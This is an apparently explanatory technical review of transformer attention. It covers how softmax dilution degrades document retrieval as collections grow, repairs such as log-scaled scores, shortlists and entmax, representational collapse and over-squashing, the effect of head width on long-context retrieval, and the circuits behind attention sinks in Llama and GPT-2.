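As the number of documents grew, the heads became less likely to give the right document the highest score. Dilution alone would not cause this, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. With 500 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 98% of queries. This fell to 51% with 2,500 documents, 33% with 5,000 and 8% with 10,000. Even the best layer reached only 14% with 10,000. Adding up the scores of all 16 heads in layer 19 gave the right answer for 6% of queries with 5,000 documents and for none with 10,000.

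The heads still beat the model's answers at every size, so some information gets lost between them and the output. But at 10,000 documents there isn't much left to lose. (A row in the paper's main results table puts the any-head figure near 100% at all sizes. The falling figures are more credible, because the detailed analysis shows the right document's scores falling as well.)

Six heads in layer 19 do most of the retrieving. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the ratio of their attention weight on the right document to their weight on all the others fell by a factor of about 2,800, which left the right document with 0.2% of the weight. Adding documents of the same difficulty would lower the ratio only by a factor of 20 and leave the right document with about 20%. The remaining factor of 140 comes from the right document's score falling relative to the others. Its highest attention score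 dropped from 25.3 to 13.9.

A score depends on one query and one key, so competition inside a softmax can't lower it. The keys barely changed, since no other document could affect them, so the query must have changed. The extra documents could affect the query only through what earlier layers had read from them. This suggests that dilution compounds, because lower layers read too much from the wrong documents and the query that a higher layer builds from the result then matches the right document less well. Gollapudi and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from how they built the model.

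The test also gets harder as it grows because near misses make up a larger share of the documents. The full set of 10,000 contains one right document and 24 near misses for each of the 400 queries. The smaller sets contain all 400 right documents plus a random selection of the near misses. A set of 500 therefore has an average of 0.25 near misses per query, compared with 24 in the full set. The number of near misses grows 96-fold while the number of documents grows 20-fold.

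Near misses alone could explain Gemini's decline. Its accuracy stays within four points of the search system's at every size, and the search system compares the query with one vector per document, without any softmax over documents. Gollapudi and colleagues cite the Gemini result as evidence that the collapse isn't specific to their model, but nobody outside Google can check Gemini's attention weights.

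HotpotQA isolates the problem better, because the search system fell only from 99.0% to 79.5% there, while BlockSearch fell from 97.0% to 0.5%. Harder documents can explain only a small part of BlockSearch's drop.

### Repairs as tests

If dilution causes the collapse, repairs that counter dilution should restore accuracy. Gollapudi and colleagues tried three such repairs. The table shows accuracy with the largest document set, which had 10,000 documents (8,607 for Natural Questions).

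| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| With a constant in the denominator | 2.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| With scores scaled by log $N$ | 16.5% | 56.8% | 30.3% |
| With a shortlist of 256 documents | 18.8% | 78.5% | 34.6% |
| With scaling and a shortlist | 20.5% | 72.5% | 34.3% |
| Search system | 20.2% | 79.5% | 39.6% |

The paper's text differs from its table in three of these cells. The text gives 17.8% for scaling on MS MARCO, and for the combination it gives 20.0% on MS MARCO and 74.5% on HotpotQA. The repairs rank the same either way, but at 20.0% the combination would score just below the search system on MS MARCO.

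Shortlisting is the most direct test because it removes competing documents without retraining the model. At layer 16, it adds up the heads' scores for each document, and from layer 17 on, the query can attend only to the 256 highest-scoring documents. This raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 0.5% to 78.5%, almost to the level of the search system.

For 96% of MS MARCO queries, the right document was among the 256, but the heads' combined scores almost never ranked it first. The scores still separated it from most of the other documents, and once those were removed, the later layers could often identify it.

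The model had trained on exactly 256 documents at a time, which weakens the test because the shortlist also returns the later layers to the conditions they were trained in. Testing shortlists of other sizes in the later layers, or a model trained with more documents, would help separate the two explanations.

**A constant in the denominator.** The second repair adds a learned constant $e^b$ to the sum in the softmax, so that a head with no good match can write less to the residual stream:

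$$\tilde a_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m) + e^b}$$

This multiplies all the weights by the same factor. If the right document had a tenth of the weight of competing documents before, it still does afterwards. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) likewise notes that such terms lower attention overall but leave the relative shares largely unchanged. The repair barely helped on any of the three datasets, as expected if the results depend on relative shares. Gollapudi and colleagues used the constant only during training. Switching it back on for the tests changed the MS MARCO result from 2.5% to 2.8%.

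**Scaling by log N.** The gap a head needs grows with $\ln N$, so the obvious repair is to make the gap grow with $\ln N$ too. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed multiplying every score by $s \ln N$, where $s$ is a learned number. The relevant token's weight becomes

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,N^{-s\Delta}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + N^{\,1 - s\Delta}}$$

As the text grows, the weight approaches one if $s\Delta$ is greater than 1 and zero if it is less than 1. With $s = 0.43$, the starting value in BlockSearch, the threshold is a gap of about 2.3. A token with a gap of 3 gets 0.88 of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 0.98 among a million. With a gap of 2, it gets 0.28 and then 0.13. The threshold no longer depends on length, but the relevant token's score still has to exceed the other tokens' scores by that much.

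Nakanishi tested the logarithm by training a 162-million-parameter model with a separate learnable multiplier for each length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned values closely followed a logarithmic curve. Models trained with scalable softmax from the start could retrieve a number hidden in texts about ten times as long as those they had trained on, while the standard model failed beyond short texts. At 8,000 tokens, the standard model's heads gave almost no attention to that number.

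Part of that advantage may have nothing to do with dilution. Nakanishi extended the range of all the models by multiplying the base of their position encoding by 50 without retraining, and this change alone hurt the standard model even on short texts. Replacing the softmax after training, or for only the last eighth of it, helped much less than using the new version throughout.

BlockSearch avoids the problem with positions, and log scaling raised its accuracy on HotpotQA from 0.5% to 56.8%. Log scaling reduced the dilution but did not eliminate it. With 10,000 MS MARCO documents, the right document's share of the attention weight in the six retrieving heads rose from 0.2% to only 1.9%, and the scaled model's accuracy was 16.5%. The unmodified model had about the same weight (1.8%) and accuracy (18.8%) with 5,000 documents. This match across two models and two document sets makes it more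 plausible that the attention weight, and not just the number of documents, determines the answers.

The scaled model also lends some support to the idea that dilution compounds across layers. With the growing factor $\ln N$ divided out of its scores, the right document's highest score fell by about 18% from the smallest set to the largest, compared with 45% in the unmodified model. The scaling applies to every layer, so the lower layers presumably degraded the query less. The comparison is rough because the two models learned scores on different scales.

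None of these repairs helps much if the scores don't single out the right document. On OBLIQ, where one task is to find maths problems that share a pattern of reasoning, a query has about 9 to 13 right documents on average, depending on the task. Even on its best task, the strongest version of BlockSearch had only 2.9% of them among its first five answers, compared with 5.7% for the search system. The repairs helped more on LIMIT, a collection of short biographies with queries such as "Who likes Joshua trees?" With 10,000 biographies, the unmodified model was right for 0.1% of queries, log scaling alone reached 1.3%, and scaling with a shortlist reached 13.5%, compared with 2.9% for the search system. But even the best version got worse as the collection grew.

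### Weights of exactly zero

Softmax dilutes because it can't give any token a weight of zero. Entmax, a family of functions that researchers use in its place, can:

$$\text{entmax}(s)_j = \big[(\alpha - 1)\,s_j - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax turns into softmax. With $\alpha = 2$, a version called sparsemax, it subtracts the threshold from each score. If two tokens score 3 and 2.5 and all the others score 0, the sparsemax threshold is 2.25, so the two tokens get weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and the others get zero, however many there are. With softmax, 1,000 tokens that score 0 would leave the highest-scoring token with 2% of the weight.

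Entmax still gives weight to a distractor that scores almost as high as the first token. Adding one token with a score of 2.9 reduces the first token's weight from 0.75 to 0.53, because the new token's score is above the threshold. Entmax therefore protects against many weak distractors but not against a few strong ones.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, proved that with entmax, adding a token with a low enough score leaves the other weights unchanged. But in a longer text, the highest scores tend to be further above the average, so a fixed version of entmax may keep only a few tokens when the answer depends on many. They therefore gave each head a learned multiplier that depends on the text's length. In a language model with 120 million parameters, different heads learned quite different multipliers, and many didn't follow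 $\ln N$ closely. A single logarithmic rule for all heads, as in Nakanishi's first experiment, may therefore be too simple.

After training on texts of 64 tokens, the method recalled stored pairs with 95.3% accuracy in texts of 65,000 tokens. It outperformed softmax, scalable softmax and plain entmax, but the task is synthetic. All the methods benefited from a position encoding other than RoPE, so the exact zeros in the attention weights don't explain all of the method's accuracy.

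Forde compared softmax and sparsemax in a different architecture, in which tokens exchange information through a small number of shared hubs. A gate sets how much of this traffic each token gets. After training on 128 tokens, the version with a softmax gate recalled 98.3% of stored facts at that length but only 3.5% at 262,144 tokens. At the longer length, distractors took 93% of the capacity that the gate distributes. The sparsemax version recalled 97.4% at the longer length, but it used a different procedure for balancing the traffic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate perfectly. Forde notes that a softmax gate whose gap grew with the logarithm of the length could work as well, so testing one would be a useful control.

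Setting most attention weights to zero saves little work if the model still has to compute every score first. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses entmax to choose blocks of text and ordinary softmax to weight the tokens inside them. While BlockSearch shortlists 256 documents for every query, DashAttention can keep one block for a query with a single clear match and many for a query that needs evidence from across the text. The selection is also differentiable, so it can be trained with the rest of the model.

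In large language models, DashAttention was about as accurate as full attention while skipping 75% of the text. If dilution had been hurting the accuracy of full attention much at these lengths, removing most of the competing tokens should have improved it, unless the selection also dropped text the models needed. BlockSearch, by contrast, was given up to 40 times as many documents as in training. Dilution probably does most of its harm in cases like this, when there are too many competing tokens for the score gaps learned in training to offset.

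## How much of a long text can one vector hold?

A transformer predicts the next token from the final residual-stream vector at the last position, so two texts that produce the same vector there get the same prediction. Because the vector has a fixed size, it can't be different for every possible long text. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the vector could hold at most about 3,900 arbitrary tokens.

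*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) comes close to that limit. The method optimises one input vector until the model, given only that vector, reproduces a chosen text. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens this way, and nearly 800 when the tokens were random.

A model doesn't optimise its vectors for storage when it reads a text. *Rep2Text* (2025) trains a decoder to reconstruct a text from the vector that Llama 3.1 8B computes at the last token in layer 10. Word overlap with the original (1 is perfect) was about 0.60 for texts of 8 tokens and 0.36 for texts of 64. The decoder recovered the topic much better than the wording. A better decoder might recover more, so these figures are lower limits on what the vector contains.

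### When two texts become one vector

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, asked how far apart the final vectors of two similar texts stay as the texts grow. Take a text of $n$ tokens and a second text that is identical except that it repeats the last token. Let $v_n$ and $v^*_{n+1}$ be their vectors at the last position after the last layer. The theorem on representational collapse holds that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, if $n$ is large enough,

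$$\lVert v_n - v^*_{n+1} \rVert_1 < \varepsilon$$

It assumes that all vectors stay within fixed limits and that the effect of the position encoding fades to zero with distance.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both texts end in the same token, so the last position starts with the same vector in each, and the residual path adds no difference. Attention dilution shrinks the weight of the extra token towards zero, and the weights on the shared tokens become nearly equal between the two texts. The attention outputs are then nearly equal too, so the next layer starts from two nearly identical vectors and the same reasoning applies.

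If a text consisted only of 1s, every position would have the same vector at every layer, whatever the length, because RoPE doesn't change the value vectors and the average of 101 identical vectors is the same as the average of 100. The model can get information about the length only from a token that differs, such as a marker at the start. Suppose a head attends evenly to the marker, which has a value of 1, and to $n$ digits with a value of 0. Its output is $1/(n+1)$, and one more digit lowers the output by $1/((n+1)(n+2))$.

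Suppose the run ends in a single 0, and a head at a later position attends evenly to all $n$ digits. If the head assigns a value of 1 to the digit 0 and a value of 0 to the digit 1, its output is $1/n$, compared with zero for a run of all 1s.

| Digits | Change caused by a single 0 at the end | Change caused by one more 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0076 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 300 | 0.0033 | 0.00001 |
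| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

These differences never reach zero, but rounding can erase them. Many models run in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. Smaller numbers are spaced more closely, so bf16 can represent 0.0033 on its own. But the head adds its output to the residual stream. If the entry there is 1, the sum of 1.0033 rounds back to 1, and the effect of the 0 at the end of the 300 digits is lost. With 32-bit numbers, the same loss would require a run of more than 16 million digits.

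The two columns differ in whether a head can single out one digit. A head can learn to attend to the 0, because the 0 has a different key from the 1s. If the 0's score is 8 higher than each 1's, it gets 91% of the weight among 300 digits. The theorem covers only the case of the extra 1, which no head can pick out this way because only its position distinguishes it from its neighbours.

### Counting and copying

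Barbero and colleagues measured the collapse in Gemma 7B, an open Google model, by asking it to count the 1s in a run. At around 50 digits, the difference that one more 1 made to the final vector was already near the limit of machine precision. The vectors took longer to converge when random digits replaced the 1s. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. These results fit the theorem's explanation, in which identical tokens cause the collapse.

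They also tested Gemini 1.5, a 2024 Google model, looking only at its outputs. They gave it a run of 1s ending in a 0 and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it started to answer "one". It did considerably better when the 0 came first and they asked for the first digit. When it had to count, its errors grew rapidly with length, and its most common answer by far was 100, which looks more like a guess than a count. Worked examples and instructions to go step by step did not solve the problem.

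The copying failure is poor evidence that the final vector ran out of capacity. Gemini did much better when the prompt included a hint that the digit is "not necessarily a 1", so it could tell the texts apart. The hint presumably changed where its heads attended.

The counting failures fit the theorem better, but they also have a simpler explanation. Attention averages its inputs, which preserves proportions but loses totals. Barbero and colleagues prove that a model with no causal mask or position encodings produces exactly the same vectors for "10" and "1100". Real models have both, but they still have to learn to turn proportions into counts, and may fail at this on texts far too short for rounding to matter. Testing whether Gemma counts better in 32-bit precision would help distinguish the two explanations.

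### Which assumptions hold in trained models

The assumption about position is the weak one because, as Barbero and colleagues acknowledge, RoPE's influence fades with distance only under special conditions on the queries and keys. They also give a counterexample in which one text's attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and another's alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The two sets of attention weights then differ by a total of 0.92 at any length, so a position encoding with such a pattern could prevent the collapse. In simulations with random, untrained queries and keys, the vectors converged under all four position encodings they tried.

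In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result without the fading assumption, which they say is absent from any standard use of language models. Their proof assumes only that the layers are continuous and the position encodings stay within fixed limits. For every $\varepsilon$ there is a fraction $\delta$, independent of text length, such that if two equally long texts have the same last token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens, the model's predictions for them differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

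This means that a needle of fixed length must eventually stop affecting the answer as the text around it grows, though the result, like the dispersion theorem, doesn't give the length at which this happens. A model that finds a 12-token needle among 50,000 tokens must have a $\delta$ below 0.00024, at least for differences large enough to change its answer. The theorem also implies that no such transformer can correctly continue, at every length, both an endless run of 0s and a sequence in which 1s keep appearing at larger and larger intervals.

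To look for this in practice, Pasten and colleagues gave several models 190 zeros to continue, then changed randomly chosen digits. Changing one digit did not alter any model's next digit in any of 100 trials. That proves little, because 0 is still the sensible prediction after 189 zeros and a single 1. Their comparison of attention functions is more informative. The output became markedly more sensitive to such changes when they scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the length, which Nakanishi proposed to counter dilution.

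Vasylenko and colleagues showed that replacing softmax with entmax can prevent the collapse in some cases. They constructed an example with a repeated last token in which entmax keeps the final vectors a fixed distance apart, however long the sequence is.

*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) presents an algorithm that can prove that a certain string in a prompt keeps the rest of the prompt from affecting the output. It works on a trained single-layer model with strings of up to 500 tokens, but its estimates are too loose to be useful for deeper models.

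Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely have different vectors at the last position. This remains true after training, and they found no identical pair in billions of comparisons on six models. The theorem doesn't contradict the results above, because it is about exact numbers. A difference of $1/n$ is never zero, so vectors can become arbitrarily close and still be distinct. With 16-bit numbers, some texts of more than 3,900 tokens must share a vector, because there are more such texts than vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization (storing numbers at lower precision) as an exception.

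They also present an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from a model's internal vectors, but it uses the vectors at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work. Even if every prompt produces a different vector, the difference is useful to the model only if it is large enough to change the model's prediction.

### Over-squashing

Barbero and colleagues explain the copying results by a second effect, over-squashing, in which information from too many sources has to fit into a vector of fixed size. They measure how much the final vector $y_n$ can change when the starting vector of token $i$ changes slightly:

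$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial y_n}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C \sum_{P:\, i \to n}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \frac{a^{(\ell)}_{j_\ell\, j_{\ell-1}}}{\beta_\ell} + [\,j_\ell = j_{\ell-1}\,] \right)$$

The sum runs over all routes $P$ from token $i$ to the last position, where $j_\ell$ is the position after layer $\ell$. The bracket is 1 if the route stays at the same position and 0 otherwise, which accounts for the residual path. The constants $C$ and $\beta_\ell$ stand for the effects of the MLPs and of normalisation, which rescales the vectors.

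This is essentially the sum behind attention rollout, and it favours early tokens for the same reason: they have more routes. The last token has only one, which stays in place through every layer. If ten tokens attend evenly and we weight attention and the residual path equally, as rollout does, the shares are:

| Layers | First token | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 28 | 0.997 | 0.00000005 |

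Barbero and colleagues prove that, under similar simplifying assumptions, the first token's share approaches one as layers are added. They regard this as a degenerate case that many mechanisms in real models prevent.

The bound is weaker evidence about a digit at the end than it seems. It is an upper limit, so a high value for the first token doesn't mean that the model uses that token. The residual path carries the last token through every layer, so its single route has a weight of at least 1 before we convert the weights to shares. The formula therefore doesn't force the last token's influence to vanish, although that influence may become small relative to everything else in the vector. In the main copying test, the question followed the digits, so the 0 at the end of the run wasn't the last token and had more than one route.

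A more basic problem is that the derivation treats attention weights as independent of the input, which, as *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out, leaves out the queries and keys. Turning a 1 into a 0 changes that token's key, so heads at later positions can attend to it more. A retrieval head would find the 0 this way, but the bound excludes this effect. In the experiment by Pasten and colleagues, changes near the end of the run affected the output most and early ones hardly at all, even though earlier positions have more routes to the output.

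The term "over-squashing" comes from research on graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of a graph. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, develops the comparison by treating each token as a node with edges to itself and to all later tokens. Lee distinguishes over-squashing, which depends on the shape of the graph, from over-smoothing, in which repeated mixing makes the vectors at all nodes alike. Over-smoothing gets worse with more layers, and residual connections slow it down. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) proves that the transformer version of over-smoothing, called rank collapse, implies representational collapse, and argues that attention sinks help limit this mixing.

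The comparison suggests remedies, since graph researchers relieve bottlenecks by adding or removing edges. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) interprets sparse attention as an example of this. But information from a remote node in an ordinary graph has to pass through many others, whereas every earlier token in a transformer is a single attention step from the last position. The main question for a transformer is therefore whether a head gives that token enough weight.

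### Looking back instead of remembering

That direct access partly makes up for the limited capacity of the final vector. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the KV cache of a model like Llama 3.1 8B contains about 8 billion numbers. The final vector has only 4,096, but it only has to contain what determines the next token. To copy a 20-digit code, a model can fetch one digit, write it, and use it to find the next, so it never needs all 20 in one vector. This may also be why *Rep2Text* recovers the topic of a text better than its wording, since the wording is still available at the earlier positions.

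Some systems need one vector for a whole document, for instance to compare it with a search query. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) compares the over-squashing bounds for two ways to get that vector. The bound for using the last position's vector includes only a token's routes to that position, while the bound for averaging the vectors at all positions also includes the token's routes to every other position after it.

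Looking back at earlier positions doesn't always help, because each stored key and value comes from a vector that had the same limits at its own position. If the question comes after the text, for example, a count of all the 1s may not be stored anywhere. The model can write intermediate totals and read them back, but everything the heads fetch at each step still has to fit into one vector. How well this works depends on what a single head can fetch.

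### The highest score and the second highest

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, prove that a softmax head can cheaply pass on the token with the highest attention score, but not the one with the second- or third-highest. The reason is that making all scores larger concentrates the weight on the top token, while no such rescaling singles out the next one. That token reaches the MLP only as part of an average, and the MLP has to separate it from the rest. To recover the token with the $k$-th highest score among $T$ tokens with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the MLPs need a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as

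$$\varepsilon^{\,1 - \frac{T-k-1}{n+1}}$$

where $k$ is at least 2 and $n$ is the width of the head. If the cost followed this formula exactly, halving the error for the second-highest token would multiply the number of parameters by these factors:

| Tokens | Head width 128 | Head width 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 106 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | about $10^{23}$ | about 370,000 |

With only 100 tokens, the exponent is positive at both widths and the formula sets no useful limit.

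A model can avoid this problem by using another head that scores the second token highest. Yu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a task that required finding $D$ different best pairs among 64 vectors. With $D$ heads in each layer, the error was around 0.00001. With one head fewer in either layer, it was 100 to 1,000 times as large. A second layer also helps, because heads in the first layer can find each token's best partner and the second layer can then choose the best pair. None of the models they trained succeeded at a task that required comparing three vectors at once. With more than 32 vectors, the error was close to that of always predicting the average answer.

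*InfoFlow* uses these results to track which input positions remain accessible from each vector. The framework also estimates how hard it is to pack several tokens into one vector. The difficulty rises steeply once the tokens together contain more numbers than the vector does. These estimates assume that inputs can be any real numbers. Text tokens come from a finite vocabulary, so the model only has to distinguish a limited number of options, which is how a single vector could encode 1,568 tokens. Yu and colleagues say that whether their framework applies to real transformers still needs testing.

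### Fewer, wider heads

If width limits what a head can do, a model with fewer but wider heads might retrieve better. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, tested this by training models with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters from scratch. At each size, the models differed only in how they divided the same total width among attention heads, so the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the size of the KV cache stayed the same. The 0.6-billion-parameter models had 16 heads of width 128, 8 of width 256 or 4 of width 512 in each layer that attends to the whole text.

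All the models were trained on 100 billion tokens in texts of 4,096 tokens, then on 8 billion tokens in texts of 262,144. The table gives their average scores out of 100 on RULER at seven text lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. RULER is a set of 13 synthetic long-text tasks, mostly needle tests.

| Model | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion (three runs, ± standard deviation) | 31.3 ± 7.8 | 35.5 ± 3.6 | 41.2 ± 5.9 |
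| 3 billion (one run) | 35.9 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
| 3 billion, after fine-tuning | 48.3 | 51.8 | 58.5 |

In the smaller models, the variation between runs is almost as large as the gain, and the larger models had only one run each. The result is still fairly convincing because the widest heads had the best average at every length and both model sizes. But even their scores fell as the text got longer. At 262,144 tokens, the fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models scored only 13.5, 15.5 and 20.6. Width made little difference on short tasks that need no retrieval and hardly changed the usual training loss, so a developer who watched only those measures would have missed the effect.

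The number of retrieval heads was similar in all three designs. In the 0.6-billion-parameter models, it averaged 7.0 out of 96 heads at width 128 and 6.3 out of 24 at width 512, so retrieval heads held a much larger share of the attention parameters in the wide design. Tokui and colleagues then repeated the long-text training with the attention matrices frozen. The average score changed by −0.01 points at width 128, +3.97 at width 256 and +7.35 at width 512, compared with the models before that training with their attention scores rescaled for longer texts. Unfreezing the matrices added about two points at every width. Most of the wide design's advantage from this stage therefore came from changes outside the attention matrices, such as in the embeddings and MLPs, which supply the vectors that the heads compare.

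Two further designs, both with eight heads, separately test finding a token and passing on its content. With queries and keys of width 512 and values of width 128, the average score was 37.8. With the widths reversed it was 31.3, no better than with a width of 128 throughout. This suggests that performance is limited more by matching the query to the right key than by how much a head can carry. One likely reason is that unrelated vectors are less likely to match by chance when they are wider. Among 100,000 random keys, the best chance match with a query typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.37 at width 128 and 0.19 at width 512.

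Some of the gain may come from position encoding rather than head width. All the designs apply RoPE to 64 numbers in each query and key, which is half of a key at width 128 but only an eighth at width 512. Wider heads therefore have a larger share of numbers that match content regardless of distance. Training the same models with RoPE on a fixed proportion of each query and key would show how much of the gain comes from width itself.

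## Why do many heads attend to the first token, and what does it cost?

In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of the attention heads give the first token more than 80% of their weight on average, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* That token is a beginning-of-sequence marker that precedes every text. It is called an attention sink because it gets this much attention despite containing no information about the text. In the 8-billion-parameter version, 46% of heads pass the same threshold. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 30% in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* and counted 94% of that smaller model's heads.

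Researchers had noticed by 2019 that many heads in smaller models attend to the first token, but the practical importance of this became clear with StreamingLLM, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2024. They wanted a model to process very long texts while keeping only recent tokens in its cache. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of the cache. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, then rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones brought perplexity back down.

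The softmax can explain the collapse, but lost information can't, because the first tokens contain almost nothing the model needs. If a head gives the first token 0.95 of its weight and spreads 0.05 over the rest of the text, removing the first token makes each remaining weight twenty times larger, because the weights must still sum to one. A head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream now adds an average of recent tokens at twenty times the strength, and many other heads do the same.

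### How a head does almost nothing

A head has to distribute all its weight even when no earlier token matches its query. To see what a sink does for it, we can split the head's output (before the output matrix) into the first token's part and everything else:

$$\text{output}_i = a_{i1}\,v_1 + (1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} \tilde a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the weights the head would assign if the first token weren't there. If the value vector $v_1$ is close to zero, the first term is negligible, and $1 - a_{i1}$ scales what the head writes from the other tokens.

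*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence marker. In the text examined, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore adds a lot to the residual stream after an apostrophe and very little anywhere else.

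For this to work in many heads, the first token needs a key that most queries match and a value that adds little. It gets both from massive activations, which are a few coordinates of its residual vector that are up to thousands of times larger than the rest. Models rescale each residual vector to a standard length before attention reads it. If one coordinate of a 4,096-coordinate vector is 1,000 and the others are all 1, rescaling reduces the large one to about 64 and the others to about 0.06. The large coordinate then determines nearly everything the head computes from the vector. The head's key matrix can turn it into a large key, while the value matrix turns it into a value near zero.

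### Where the signal comes from

RoPE encodes only distances, so a model that uses it has no position vector that identifies the first token. The marker could identify it, but when Peng and colleagues removed the marker from Llama 3.1 8B's input, the heads attended to the first ordinary token instead. From the third layer on, 95.4% of heads had a sink at the first position with the marker, and 95.3% did without it. Only the first two layers changed noticeably.

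Peng and colleagues explain this by the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, whereas every later token gets an average. Averaging shortens vectors that point in different directions. If all value vectors have length 1 and two of them have an average cosine similarity of $c$, the expected squared length of the output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_j a_{ij} v_j \Big\rVert^2 = c + (1-c)\sum_j a_{ij}^2$$

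With $c = 0.3$, the output has length 1 at the first position, about 0.61 at a position that attends evenly to ten tokens, and 0.56 at one that attends evenly to 64. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64. The MLPs of the first two layers then turn this difference into a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the first word is. Peng and colleagues call these two layers the P0-Sink Circuit.

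Gu and colleagues (2025) had earlier observed that the sink disappears in Llama and Mistral models when a text consists of one repeated token. The account explains this too, because the average of identical vectors is the same as any one of them, so the first position no longer stands out.

Most of the evidence for this circuit comes from measurements, but Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested it causally in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. In Llama 2 7B, they changed the mask so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, and left the mask unchanged for later tokens. The token at index 10 became a new sink.

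In a second experiment, they left the mask alone and changed the token's attention output $o$ directly, moving it further from the average output $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

Increasing $\lambda$ also turned the token into a sink, but multiplying $o$ by $\lambda$ did not. For example, if $\mu$ is (3, 3), $o$ is (4, 2) and $\lambda$ is 3, the first operation gives (6, 0) and the second gives (12, 6), which is longer than $o$ but points in the same direction.

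Li and colleagues conclude that the signal is variance. The output at the first position varies a lot across texts, while averaging makes the outputs at later positions more alike. They also traced the rest of the path in Llama 2, where the first token's unusual vector strongly activates a few MLP neurons with very large weights. These neurons write to only a few coordinates, which produces the massive activations.

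Peng and colleagues describe the first position's output as unusually consistent in direction, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. But Peng and colleagues' own formula supports Li and colleagues. With $c = 0.3$, a single value vector has a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the direction that all value vectors share, while an even average of ten has 0.90, so the averages are more consistent. Both descriptions can still be right, since the first token's vector may vary a lot when it enters the MLPs and very little when it leaves them.

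### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, and a learned constant, the query bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the sink in the 124-million-parameter version depends on both. The first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with massive activations, which the key matrices of later heads turn into a key that matches the query bias. Since the bias is the same for every query, the first token gets a higher score from every position.

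The test used 300 texts of 40 tokens each. The table gives the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the first token's word embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
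| Swap the MLP-processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the massive activations | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns | 0.563 |

In GPT-2, the sink almost vanishes when position 1 receives the position vector of position 2, even though the mask still lets position 1 attend only to itself. The mask alone is therefore not enough to produce a strong sink in GPT-2. Llama forms sinks with neither position vectors nor a query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that each part of their circuit is unnecessary in some other architecture, so a fix that removes sinks from one model may do nothing in another.

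The three accounts agree that an early MLP amplifies whatever distinguishes the first position into a few huge coordinates, and that later heads match the resulting key. They disagree about what distinguishes that position, and the answer probably varies between models. In Mistral 7B v0.3, for example, removing the marker lowered the share of heads with a sink from 87% to 2%, so that model depends on the marker's embedding. Peng and colleagues suspect that this dependence comes from training with attention restricted to recent tokens, but they leave the question to future work.

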